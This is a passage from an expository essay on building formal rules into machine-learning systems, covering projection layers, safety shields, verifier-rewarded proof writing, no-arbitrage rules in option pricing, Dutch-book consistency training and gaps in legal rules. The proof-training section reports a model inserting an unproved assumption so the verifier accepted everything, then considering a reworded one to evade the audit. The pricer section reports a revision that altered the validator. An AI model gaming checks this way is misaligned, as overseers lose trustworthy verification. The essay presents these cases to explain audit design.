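A final layer can enforce a rule by moving the network's output to the nearest point in the permitted set. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) trains the network with this projection in place, so that it learns to produce outputs that are good after the correction. If a pricer's raw output is $14, $9 and $3, and we apply only the butterfly condition, the nearest permitted prices are about $14.17, $8.67 and $3.17. The middle price now equals the average of the outer two. The rule holds whatever the network computed, and the developer has no coefficient to tune.

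Building a rule into a network doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compares three networks with the same design on a problem with nine outputs and four constraints. The network with a projection layer satisfied the constraints to within numerical precision and had a lower error than the unconstrained network. The network with a soft penalty still violated the constraints.

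Projection works well when the permitted set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted outputs is also permitted. Even then, Grontas and colleagues compute the projection in a limited number of steps, so the output can violate an inequality slightly. *CAffNet* (2026) proves exact compliance for the narrower class of linear rules, which may change with the input, and shows that a network restricted this way can still approximate a very wide range of functions. These methods suit the no-arbitrage conditions across strikes, which are linear, but they usually don't suit the thresholds and either-or conditions that make up much of tax law.

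Projection can also produce an answer that satisfies the rule but not the client's request. Suppose a client with a $1,200 overpayment asks to carry forward exactly $300, and the return shows that $300 plus a refund of $950. The refund should be cut to $900. Projection instead spreads the $50 error evenly and gives the nearest permitted pair, a $925 refund and $275 carried forward.

For systems that act step by step, such as driving systems, developers can use a shield, a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions as the system runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates one on a simulated agent that must cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Without the shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward even though it kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

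A shield uses a model of the world to predict which actions are unsafe, and its guarantee holds only within that model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also points out that standard shields for environments with random outcomes do not keep the probability of a bad outcome below the chosen limit. A driving system has both problems, because other drivers are unpredictable and may do things the model leaves out.

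| Method | Strongest compliance it offers | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a verifier | More outputs pass, with no guarantee | Some attempts scoring better than others |
| Fixed penalty | Fewer or smaller breaches, with no guarantee | A well-chosen coefficient |
| One multiplier | The limit holds on average over the training data | Training that settles |
| A multiplier for each example | The limit holds in each training case | Training that settles, and limits the model can meet |
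| Projection | The rule holds for every input | A suitable permitted set and an accurate projection |
| Shield | Every action is safe by the shield's standard | A correct model of the environment |

### Training a model to write proofs

Many rules are too irregular to build into a network, so developers have to rely on rewards from a verifier. Software is a strong test of this approach. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, October 2026).

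Each task comes with a specification that the model must return unchanged. One example asks for a program that searches a list for a value. The specification requires that the position the program returns either contains the value or is just past the end of the list, and that no earlier position contains the value. The model writes the program and adds notes that help the verifier prove that the program meets the specification. A typical note is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read which parts of the proof failed, run the program and revise it.

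The tasks came from two collections. The first, DafnyBench, contains mostly small programs, such as textbook algorithms, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The second, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), adds formal specifications to 500 real issues from widely used Python projects. In these tasks, the model captures the corrected code's intended behavior in a program written for Nagini, a Python verifier.

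A verifier divides a proof into separate obligations. Instead of rewarding only complete proofs, Ma and colleagues give credit for the share of obligations that the verifier can establish. They call this the obligation ratio:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

For each category c, r_c is the share of obligations met and w_c is the weight. The sums include only the categories that the task has. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions, which state what must be true when the program finishes, have a weight of 1.0. Preconditions, which must hold whenever one routine calls another, and safety conditions, such as never reading past the end of a list, have a weight of 0.5. Invariants and proofs that the program stops have a weight of 0.25.

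Suppose a program meets one of two postconditions, both of its safety conditions and one of two invariants. Then

Ω = (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.125 / 1.75 ≈ 0.64

A pass-or-fail reward would give this program zero, the same as one that met none of its obligations. The researchers fix the number of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its ratio by adding easy ones. The weights are unequal because otherwise a program that met many trivial obligations could score about as well as one that made real progress on the postcondition.

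The full score adds a bonus and two penalties:

score = Ω − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the proof assumes what it should prove + 2 if the program verifies honestly

A fully verified program has an Ω of 1 and gets the bonus, so it scores 3. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification gets no bonus and incurs the penalty of 1, so it scores at most 0. If the model makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, the program scores at most −2, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. The incomplete program above still scores 0.64, more than the model can get by cheating in either way.

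The penalties were necessary. On DafnyBench, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the model's size, and this fell to near zero for the largest model. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, and the model inserted an unproved assumption that made the verifier accept everything. The audit caught it, but on the next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get through. The audit searches for a list of known constructs, so it catches only the assumptions on that list.

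### How much the graded reward helped

When it had to write both code and proof, the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, went from verifying 66.1 percent of held-out DafnyBench tasks to 93.5 percent. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0 percent. Supervised training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered its score to 53.2 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that finished proofs don't teach a model how to repair a failing one. The supervised model was probably also at a disadvantage because it was trained on single complete answers, while the test rewards revision.

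They attribute the weakness of the pass-or-fail reward to groups in which every attempt fails, which is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. On an easier task, where the model was given a correct program and had to add only the proof notes, the two rewards produced similar results, at 76.7 and 75.2 percent. The untrained model had verified about two-thirds of the tasks in both settings, so total failure was not obviously more common in the harder setting, where the graded reward helped most.

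Adding proof notes to the SWE-Proof programs is a clearer case. The untrained model succeeded on 3.1 percent of them, and training with partial credit raised this to 68.8 percent. None of the four smaller models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ever got above 3.4 percent. Partial credit can make up for rare success, but only if the model is capable enough to make progress.

The largest model's success rate at writing both code and proof for SWE-Proof rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. A second model, trained only to write proof notes, helped by completing proofs that the main model had left unfinished. Without the second model, the best result was 87.5 percent. The perfect score may also rest on fewer tasks than the 109 in the held-out set, because no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3 or 87.5 percent, whereas 18 and 28 tasks out of 32 would.

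General-purpose models can do this work without the special training. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6 percent of the DafnyBench tasks and 97.3 percent of the SWE-Proof tasks.

### From a verified program to a working repair

A user who reports a bug wants the project's code repaired, and the verified program is only a model of that code. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues therefore required the largest model to submit a patch to the real project along with the verified program. They judged the patch with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The share of held-out issues the model resolved rose from 59.6 to 72.5 percent, a much smaller gain than on the proofs.

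In the best round, 95 of the 109 programs passed the verifier, but only 79 of the patches passed the tests. So in at least 16 cases the model proved its program correct but failed to repair the project. The verifier never checks the patch, so the tests are needed to measure whether success on the formal task carries over to what the user asked for.

According to Ma, Mikek and colleagues, a verified program implies a working repair only if the patch does the same thing as the program and the proof's assumptions about existing code are correct. They tested both conditions extensively when they built the benchmark, including by running their own versions of the programs against the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. But they describe the link as audited, not proved, and they do not guarantee that a specification captures everything the person who reported the issue meant.

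In the experiment that reached 72.5 percent, the reward also included test results on the training issues, so the model was directly trained to write better patches. Even that gain therefore doesn't show that learning to write proofs improves repairs. When the researchers removed the second model, the best result was 68.8 percent and the upward trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Tests also miss errors, because they run the real code on only a few inputs. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the SWE-Proof issues without any specification, 85.0 percent of its patches passed every test. They then used AI auditors to look for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the known correct one, and only 58.2 percent passed this check. A proof covers every input, but it applies to a model of the code rather than the code itself.

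### Which fields offer the same conditions

The training relied on having a good specification from the start. In tests by Ma, Mikek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved between 83.8 and 85.6 percent of issues when it wrote its own specification and checked its work against it, about the same as with no specification. When it received a correct one, it resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 percent. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification still added 6.9 points over that information alone. However, the researchers built the correct specifications from existing patches and tests, which is an unusual advantage.

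*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for writing specifications that reject outputs known to be wrong. Rewarding it for specifications that pass the verifier isn't enough, because a specification that requires nothing will always pass. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. One specification requires only that the answer be at least as large as every number in a non-empty list, so it would accept 100 for a list whose largest number is 5. It rejects one of four wrong outputs, so it scores 0.25. A second specification also requires the answer to be in the list, and it scores 0.75. This method needs a working program to show what the right outputs are, so it can't help when nobody yet knows what the system should do.

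Checking also has to be fast, because the verifier runs constantly during training. Ma and colleagues gave it up to 30 seconds to check a Dafny program and 90 seconds for a Nagini program. Each training step took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, and most of that time went to generating programs and updating the model rather than to verification.

Option pricing meets these conditions very well. The no-arbitrage inequalities are already formal, a program can check them almost instantly, and the size of a violation provides graded feedback. Developers may not need a reward, since they can build many of the inequalities into the model.

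Tax preparation partly meets them. Checks on a return take little compute, and a return has many lines, so a developer could give credit for each rule it satisfies, as Ω does for each obligation. But much of the specification is still prose that someone has to translate, and the checks can't catch unreported income. Some driving limits, such as speed and distance from the car ahead, are easy to measure, but whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on what other people do next.

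Formal rules are hardest to turn into a training signal in some of the fields where human raters do badly. A program can check whether a statute cited in a legal argument exists, but no one has a formal specification of a sound legal argument or good financial advice.

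## No-arbitrage rules in finance: what they settle and what they leave open

Option pricing is the most favourable test case for the completeness premise, the claim that the rules leave no choice that matters, because its basic rules need no interpretation. But those rules usually permit a range of prices, often wide enough to matter a great deal to buyers and sellers.

### What follows from ruling out arbitrage

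An arbitrage is a set of trades that can make money and cannot lose any. If traders can buy, sell and borrow freely, they will take any arbitrage, which moves prices until it disappears. Theorists therefore assume that market prices contain no arbitrage and work out what that implies.

Some of the implications are equations. A put option is the right to sell a share at the strike price on a fixed date. A trader who buys a call and sells a put with the same strike and date will end up paying the strike and receiving the share, whatever the share is worth by then. The call minus the put must therefore cost the same as the share minus the present value of the strike. This is put–call parity, and for a share that pays no dividends it reads

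C − P = S − K·e^(−rτ)

where C is the price of the call, P the price of the put, S the share price, K the strike, r the interest rate and τ the time to expiry. With zero interest, a share at $100 and a strike of $95, the call must cost $5 more than the put. Suppose the call costs $9 and the put only $3. A trader can sell the call, buy the put and buy the share for $94 in total, and she will receive $95 at expiry in every case. But parity fixes only the gap between the two options. It permits prices of $9 and $4, and it equally permits $15 and $10.

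The fundamental theorem of asset pricing describes all the permitted prices at once. In its simplest form, it covers a market with a limited number of possible outcomes. Prices allow no arbitrage if, and only if, someone could give each outcome a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one, so that every asset satisfies

price today = e^(−rτ) × Σ (weight × payoff)

The weights behave like probabilities, but they don't have to match anyone's beliefs about what will happen. The theorem guarantees at least one set of weights, and there may be many.

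### A call that may cost anything between $0 and $10

Suppose a share costs $100, interest is zero, and in a year the share will be worth $120, $100 or $80. The weighted average of these values has to be $100, so the top and bottom outcomes must have equal weights, giving (q, 1 − 2q, q) for any q between 0 and ½. A call with a strike of $100 pays $20 if the share rises and nothing otherwise, so its price is $20q, which can be anything above $0 and below $10.

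A call price of $10 allows arbitrage. A trader could sell the call, borrow $40 and buy half a share. After repaying the loan she would have $20, $10 or $0, which covers the call in every outcome and leaves her $10 if the share price has not moved. At $0, a buyer gets a chance of a payoff without paying anything. Between those limits, no mix of shares and borrowing guarantees a profit against someone who quotes, for example, $2 or $8.

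If the middle outcome is impossible, the weights must be ½ and ½ and the call must cost exactly $10, because half a share combined with a $40 loan pays the same as the call in both remaining outcomes. The Black–Scholes formula, the best-known option pricing formula, gives a single price for a similar reason. It assumes that the share's volatility is constant and that traders can adjust their holdings continuously at no cost, so a changing mixture of shares and borrowing reproduces the option. Real volatility does change, and without the assumption of constant volatility the rules generally permit a range of prices again.

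Pricers narrow the range by using market quotes. If the $100 call trades at $6, then q is 0.3, and a call with a strike of $110 must cost $3. In the first section's example, calls traded at $14 for a $90 strike and $3 for a $110 strike, so the $100 call could trade anywhere from $4 to $8.50. If a call with a strike of $80 also trades at $21.50, the lower limit rises to $6.50.

Market quotes reflect traders' forecasts and their dislike of risk. A pricing model fitted to those quotes has therefore learned from human preferences, though from traders who staked money instead of raters who compared outputs.

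### Why a consistent price is not a reason to buy

Suppose three clients can buy the $100 call for $6. The first thinks the share has a 50 percent chance of rising, so she expects an average payoff of $10. The second puts the chance at 20 percent and expects $4. The third agrees with the first but needs the $6 for rent. The price allows no arbitrage in any of these cases, but buying the call makes sense for at most the first client. An adviser that checked only for arbitrage would have no basis for advising them differently.

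A trading desk faces a similar problem. Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces*, trained a simulated market maker to quote prices for buying and selling options. It kept arbitrage violations at or near zero and made a profit in most periods of the trading day. But its reward had to include much more than the no-arbitrage rules. The reward included the spread earned between buying and selling prices, minus trading costs and penalties for building up large positions and for the average size of its worst losses. The weight of that last penalty depends on how much risk the desk's owners are willing to take, and no theorem determines it.

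### Two rules for a volatility surface

Traders usually quote an option by its implied volatility, the volatility that makes the Black–Scholes formula produce the option's market price. If the formula's assumptions were true, all options on a given share would have the same implied volatility. In practice, implied volatility varies with the strike and expiry date, and a volatility surface shows this variation.

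The arbitrage rules for a surface are easiest to write in terms of total variance, w = σ²τ, where σ is the implied volatility and τ is the time to expiry in years. Log-moneyness, k = ln(K/F), measures how far the strike K is from the forward price F, which is the price agreed today for delivering the share at expiry. Under the calendar rule, total variance at any fixed k must not fall as the expiry date gets later. If a three-month option has an implied volatility of 40 percent, its total variance is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, so the one-year option at the same k must have an implied volatility of at least 20 percent.

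The butterfly rule requires the call price to be convex in the strike. The curvature of the price at each strike is proportional to the weight that market prices give to the share finishing near that strike. A concave stretch would mean a negative weight, which the fundamental theorem of asset pricing rules out.

### What a penalty did to accuracy

*Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, a thesis by Pablo Rodriguez Manzi, compares six neural network designs of about the same size for filling in missing parts of a volatility surface. He used 10,000 synthetic surfaces from the Heston model, in which volatility itself moves randomly, and 3,900 real surfaces from 2008 to 2025 for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each surface was a grid of 8 expiry dates and 25 strikes.

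He then added a penalty for breaking a butterfly rule. He first trained three of the designs on synthetic surfaces, then tested the penalty with them on real data. The table shows each network's error on the missing points, in percentage points of volatility, and the share of points that broke the rule, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Network | Error, synthetic | Breaches, synthetic | Error, SPY | Breaches, SPY |
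|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.49 → 0.47 | 45.1% → 31.8% | 0.52 → 0.66 | 33.4% → 24.2% |
| U-Net (convolutional) | 0.48 → 0.45 | 44.9% → 36.0% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 35.3% → 28.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.72 → 0.60 | 43.2% → 30.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Transformer | 0.45 → 0.47 | 45.0% → 30.6% | 0.54 → 0.67 | 42.3% → 21.6% |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.70 → 0.69 | 45.0% → 37.1% | not tested | not tested |
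| Fully connected | 0.57 → 0.65 | 44.3% → 38.9% | not tested | not tested |

On synthetic data, the penalty made all three convolutional networks, which process neighbouring grid points together, more accurate, but each was trained only once. When Rodriguez Manzi averaged three runs, the U-Net's error stayed at 0.44 with or without the penalty, while the plain convolutional network still improved slightly at a lower penalty weight. It is safer to conclude that the penalty did not make these two networks less accurate.

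On real data, the penalty raised the error of every network Rodriguez Manzi tested by 24 to 37 percent. He attributes the difference to the data. Heston surfaces are smooth and, he says, convex, while real ones are noisier and have genuinely non-convex features. His rule is not quite the no-arbitrage condition, so those features may not be arbitrages. If they were, the extra error might be a good sign, since the networks would be moving away from bad quotes.

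### A rule that forbids legitimate prices

The thesis requires total variance, not the call price, to be convex, and in log-moneyness instead of the strike. Written in terms of total variance, with w′ and w″ for its first and second derivatives in k, the exact condition is

(1 − k·w′/(2w))² − (w′²/4)·(1/w + 1/4) + w″/2 ≥ 0

Where the total variance curve is flat, w′ is zero and the exact condition reduces to 1 + w″/2 ≥ 0. The second derivative can then be as low as −2, but the thesis's rule requires it to be at least 0. A surface can therefore be mildly concave in total variance and still have convex prices. The rule can also fail to exclude real arbitrages. A straight line always passes it, but at k = 0, with w at 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, the left side of the exact condition is about −0.58.

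The synthetic data are evidence that the difference matters. Heston prices contain no arbitrage by construction, yet about 8.6 percent of the points on the true surfaces break the thesis's rule. The coarse grid can't be the cause, although Rodriguez Manzi blames it. His test compares the slopes on either side of each grid point, and on a convex curve the slope on the right is never smaller than the slope on the left, however far apart the points are. So either the true curves are concave in places or the computed volatilities contain numerical errors.

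Heston curves can certainly be concave. For short expiries and strikes near the forward price, their total variance is approximately

w ≈ τ·v₀·(1 + ρz/2 + (1/12 − 7ρ²/48)·z²), where z = ξk/v₀

Here v₀ is the current variance, ξ sets how sharply the variance moves, and ρ is the correlation between the share price and its variance. The curve is concave when ρ is below about −0.76, and the thesis illustrates its synthetic surfaces with correlations as low as −0.9. With ρ at −0.9, v₀ at 0.04, ξ at 0.4 and one month to expiry, w″ at the forward price is about −0.02. That breaks the thesis's rule, but the left side of the exact condition is about 0.97, far from a violation. Legitimate concavity could therefore plausibly explain some or even most of the 8.6 percent. Rerunning the test on prices would distinguish legitimate concavity from numerical error.

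The same doubt applies to the networks. According to the thesis, those trained without a penalty broke the rule by about 0.01 on average. If that figure measures the second derivative, as the penalty does, it is far below the 2 that the exact condition allows on a flat stretch, and many of the breaches may not have been arbitrages. Some of the accuracy lost on SPY data may also have come from the penalty pushing the networks away from correct prices. The expressible premise therefore fails in a field where it should be easiest to satisfy, since both versions of the rule take one line of algebra.

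### Getting networks to keep the rule

Even a correctly written rule can be ineffective as a training penalty. *Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the price form of the butterfly rule. It tests a model that generates possible surfaces for the next day on 100 US stocks, half of which were not in the training data. The version with no arbitrage penalty had the lowest violation score, 0.00081, compared with 0.00086 for the version trained to avoid arbitrage. This small gap comes from a single training run and may be chance, but the penalty did not bring a large improvement.

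Yang and colleagues suggest that the training surfaces were already close to arbitrage-free, so a model could avoid most arbitrage just by imitating them. They also point out that the penalty applied to the model's rough estimates during training, not to its finished surfaces. Checking the finished surfaces worked better. When they generated 1,000 surfaces for each day and gave less weight to those with more arbitrage, the unpenalised model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.37. The observed surfaces, which they had smoothed from market quotes, scored 0.97.

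*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) identifies a general weakness of penalties. A penalty has no effect where the curve already satisfies the rule, so later training steps can push the network back into violation. The paper adds a second network whose output is always positive. If the rule is that a curve must never slope downwards, the second network is trained to match the first network's slope, while the first is trained to make its slope match the second's output. Because the match is never perfect, training keeps pushing the first network towards positive slopes even after it satisfies the rule.

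They tested this by fitting a rising curve to 100 noisy observations, repeating the training 100 times and checking the slope at 10,000 points each time. Their method produced no violations in any run, while the penalty avoided violations in only 2 runs. The multipliers that Ramirez and colleagues recommend also avoided violations in only 2 runs when used alone, and in 73 with an added penalty.

However, the method fitted the training data slightly worse than the penalty did, with an average error of 0.096 compared with 0.092. A network built so that its output could only rise also had no violations and fitted better, with an error of 0.085, but designs of that kind exist only for a few simple rules. Wiedemann and colleagues also apply their method to volatility surfaces and describe the resulting model as robustly free of arbitrage. Better enforcement makes it more important to state the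 rule exactly, because a network that always obeys an overly strict rule can never produce the legitimate prices that the rule excludes.

### Checking option pricers that an AI writes

A pricing program can pass every no-arbitrage test and still give wrong prices. For a one-year call with a strike of $100 on a $100 share and zero interest, the Black–Scholes formula gives $7.97 if volatility is 20 percent and $11.92 if it is 30 percent. Either volatility produces a full set of prices that satisfies parity and both surface rules, so a program that used 30 percent by mistake would still pass.

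Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore add other checks in *RIDGE*. In their system, Claude Opus 4.8 writes pricers for five models of random volatility and revises them when tests find faults. The system first confirms that the method agrees with its mathematical sources, that the code follows the method and that every price is a finite number. It then runs consistency tests for put–call parity, call prices that fall as the strike rises, convexity, and implied probabilities that are never negative and add up to one. Finally, it compares the prices with a reference, preferably published values.

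The reference was necessary. For a model with random interest rates, the fourth version of the pricer satisfied put–call parity to the limit of the computer's precision but differed from the reference by 1.4 percentage points of volatility. It also still failed some other consistency tests. The fifth version covered a wider range of possible variances on a finer grid, which reduced the difference to 0.02 points.

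References also miss errors that consistency tests catch. In a comparison run, the language model could run its code and compare the result with one published price, but had no consistency or stress tests. It stopped after three versions and kept fixed numerical settings that fail under more extreme conditions. With the full set of tests, the model found those failures and replaced the fixed settings with adaptive ones.

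Someone also has to decide which breaches are acceptable. Cheng and colleagues allow pricers that use random simulation a hundred times more error in put–call parity than other pricers. Their system can label a remaining breach "expected" and stop trying to fix it if the developer declared the conditions where it occurs abnormal in advance, or if repeated repairs have failed and there is a theoretical explanation. Under extreme settings, and for strikes far above the share price, the finished Heston pricer still breaks the rule that calls get cheaper as the strike rises. In another run, the last revision corrected a mistake in the validator instead of the pricer.

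### Training language models against Dutch books

The same mathematics applies to probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a language model gives a claim a probability of 70 percent and its negation 50 percent. A trader can sell it two bets, one on each, for $1.20 in total, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. Exactly one will win, so the trader makes 20 cents either way.

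In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models to minimise the profit such a trader could guarantee. Checking all of a model's probabilities together is intractable in general, so the trader bet on pairs, either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two question formats. In the first experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the typical profit from negation bets on new claims was 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer questions correctly.

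However, two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. Dragonevskiy found that this can happen when a model gives every claim a probability of 50 percent, or when it gives extreme probabilities that are consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts. Neither offers the trader a profit, so the no-arbitrage rule alone does not discourage either.

Dragonevskiy had predicted this problem and added a term that rewards accurate probabilities on claims with known answers. Eight of the next ten runs then met his standard for stability, and the models answered factual questions about as well as those trained without the trader. Used alone, the term reduced the profit from negation bets by a factor of 2.4 but did not make answers more consistent across question formats, an improvement that came from the trader. The combination worked because each part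 supplied what the other lacked, but the known answers had to come from outside the rules.

A low score can also mislead. Before any training, a 7-billion-parameter model looked almost perfectly consistent on the main measure, but it was also close to certain about nearly everything. Extreme confidence satisfies several of the tests automatically, so Dragonevskiy concludes that the measure can't by itself distinguish good judgement from what he calls "confident degeneration". He also accepts that consistency doesn't prevent factual errors, since someone can believe in a flat Earth without contradicting themselves.

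### Arbitrage that traders leave in place

No-arbitrage rules also rest on the assumption that somebody will take the free profit. Trading costs often prevent this when the breach is small. In the butterfly example from the first section, a trader collects $1 by trading four options. If each option costs 30 cents to trade, she starts 20 cents down.

Practitioners also tolerate possible breaches of no-arbitrage rules for convenience. Hagan's formula for SABR, another model of random volatility, became an industry standard because it is fast, smooth and easy to fit to market data. Reghai, Tarsissi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* that it can also produce prices that allow arbitrage.

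Currency markets provide a larger and more lasting exception. Covered interest parity links the exchange rate today, the rate agreed now for a future exchange and the interest rates in the two currencies:

forward rate = spot rate × (1 + dollar interest) / (1 + euro interest)

Suppose a euro costs $1.10 today and one-year interest rates are 4 percent in dollars and 2 percent in euros. The one-year forward rate should be about $1.1216. If it is $1.125, a bank can borrow $110 million, convert it to €100 million and lend that for a year. It also agrees now to sell the €102 million it will receive, which brings in $114.75 million. After repaying $114.4 million, it keeps $350,000 with no currency risk.

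For major currencies, gaps like this were usually negligible before the financial crisis of 2007–08 but have persisted for years since. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, concluded that neither credit risk nor transaction costs explained them. The gaps were especially large for contracts that would appear on banks' balance sheets at the end of a quarter, when many banks report their positions to regulators.

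The trade has no currency risk, but it uses space on a bank's balance sheet. Suppose the bank must fund 5 percent of its assets with shareholders' money, and shareholders expect a return ten percentage points above what lenders charge. The $110 million position then costs an extra $550,000 a year, more than the profit. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, describe another obstacle, which is that arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money. If a gap widens before it closes, they show losses, and their investors may withdraw and force them to abandon the trade just when it has become most attractive.

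In this market, building covered interest parity into a pricer as a hard constraint would expose its developers to the kind of exploitation the rule was meant to prevent. The pricer would quote $1.1216 for forward euros. Clients could buy at that price, resell at $1.125 and keep about a third of a cent per euro.

They could repair the rule by allowing for the cost of the trade. If using the balance sheet costs half a percent of the amount borrowed, and the reverse trade costs the same, the rule permits forward rates from about $1.116 to $1.127, a range that includes the market rate. But the width of that range depends on banks' funding costs and capital requirements, which someone has to measure and keep up to date. The desk also still has to choose a rate within the range.

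## Where legal rules run out

The expressible premise, that people can write a field's rules formally without loss, is harder to satisfy in law than in finance. Anyone could correct the mistranslated butterfly condition by comparing it with the exact one, but a legal text often has no exact version. Sometimes the drafters didn't foresee a case, and sometimes they deliberately left a decision to judges. Anyone who translates law into code needs to know which happened, because filling in an oversight completes the rule, but replacing a judge's discretion with a fixed answer changes the law.

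### Five kinds of trouble

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses his example to introduce open texture, the uncertainty at the edges of general words. Hart called the clear cases a word's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Open texture is normally an unintended gap, since whoever drafted the ban probably never thought about memorial tanks. Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it. In a passage that Caputo quotes, Hart explains that lawmakers know only some of the facts that future cases will bring and have only partly decided what they would want in those cases.

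A standard such as "reasonable care" is usually meant to give courts discretion. In the English case Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had followed his own best judgement. The court held him to the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take. A programmer could replace this standard with a minimum distance of 20 metres, but that would be a different law. It would excuse a farmer who left smouldering hay at 21 metres and penalise one who built a safe stack at 19.

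Legislators have good reasons to write standards. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests software for finding court explanations of statutory terms, treats vague words and abstract standards as necessary in legislation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, add that vague wording lets a law adapt to new circumstances. It can also help a bill pass, because legislators who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer. But US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour.

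Many legal rules are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception applies. Under German law, a period triggered by an event starts the next day. A one-month period triggered on 31 January 2027 would end on 31 February, so an exception moves the end to 28 February. That is a Sunday, so another exception moves it to Monday 1 March. Formal languages handle written exceptions well, and these are neither gaps nor grants of discretion. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language for statutes in which each general rule has a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If two apply, it reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. Unwritten exceptions are harder to handle. A ban on vehicles that doesn't mention ambulances will keep them out unless someone adds the exception.

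Conflicts between rules are mostly gaps too, although legal systems have ways to settle many of them. US federal law overrides conflicting state law, for instance, but no state's law outranks another's. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a hypothetical car accident that earlier researchers had presented to 61 US federal judges. The injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the choice between their laws changed the award by $500,000. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, a standard that gives the judge some discretion.

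Legal rules also run out when something happens that nobody foresaw. In Taylor v Caldwell (1863), a music hall burned down, and the contract for its use did not provide for fire. The court supplied a term making both sides' duties depend on the hall's continued existence. In a 1990 Ohio case, a contract relied on a price list that was no longer published. These gaps were unintended, but Arbel and Hoffman (2026) point out in *Generative Gap Filling* that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete deliberately because they disagree. A program that completes such a contract gives one side something it never won in negotiation.

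### One small rule and four readings of it

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, formalised a rule for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube around a grid of nine cells. In ordinary language, the centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green. In their logic, this becomes

R2: cube ⇒ obligatory: not in cell 4
R4: green sign ⇒ permitted: in cell 4
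R4 > R2

The last line makes the permission defeat the prohibition when both apply. But to enforce R2, a program has to decide what counts as being in the cell. The cube is 9 cm wide, so if its centre is 3 cm outside the boundary, its near edge is 1.5 cm inside. The text doesn't specify whether the cube is then in the cell, or whether it breaks the rule by passing through the cell without stopping.

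Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under each combination. The robot had discarded any plan it predicted would break the law, and the table shows how often it complied with R2.

| When the rule applies | Only the cube's centre counts | Any part of the cube counts |
|---|---|---|
| Along the whole path | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Only where the cube rests | 97.8% | 83.3% |

All four translations are faithful, yet the choice between them changes the compliance rate by 32 percentage points. Waldner and colleagues observe that a legislator would never see this choice, which became apparent only when they built the system. They propose that each rule include the measurement its drafters had in mind. That would return the decision to the lawmaker, but only for ambiguities someone had already noticed.

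The same problem affects rules about what a system must do. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) encodes legal rules for an AI agent and acknowledges that "stop a person" could mean warning, blocking or tackling someone. Its encoding also cannot resolve conflicting obligations, which are common in real law.

A formal rule also needs correct facts. Another rule in Waldner and colleagues' system orders the cube out of the centre if it enters illegally. The system issued that order 129 times, and 68 of those times the cube wasn't in the centre.

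### What strict logic removes from a confidentiality agreement

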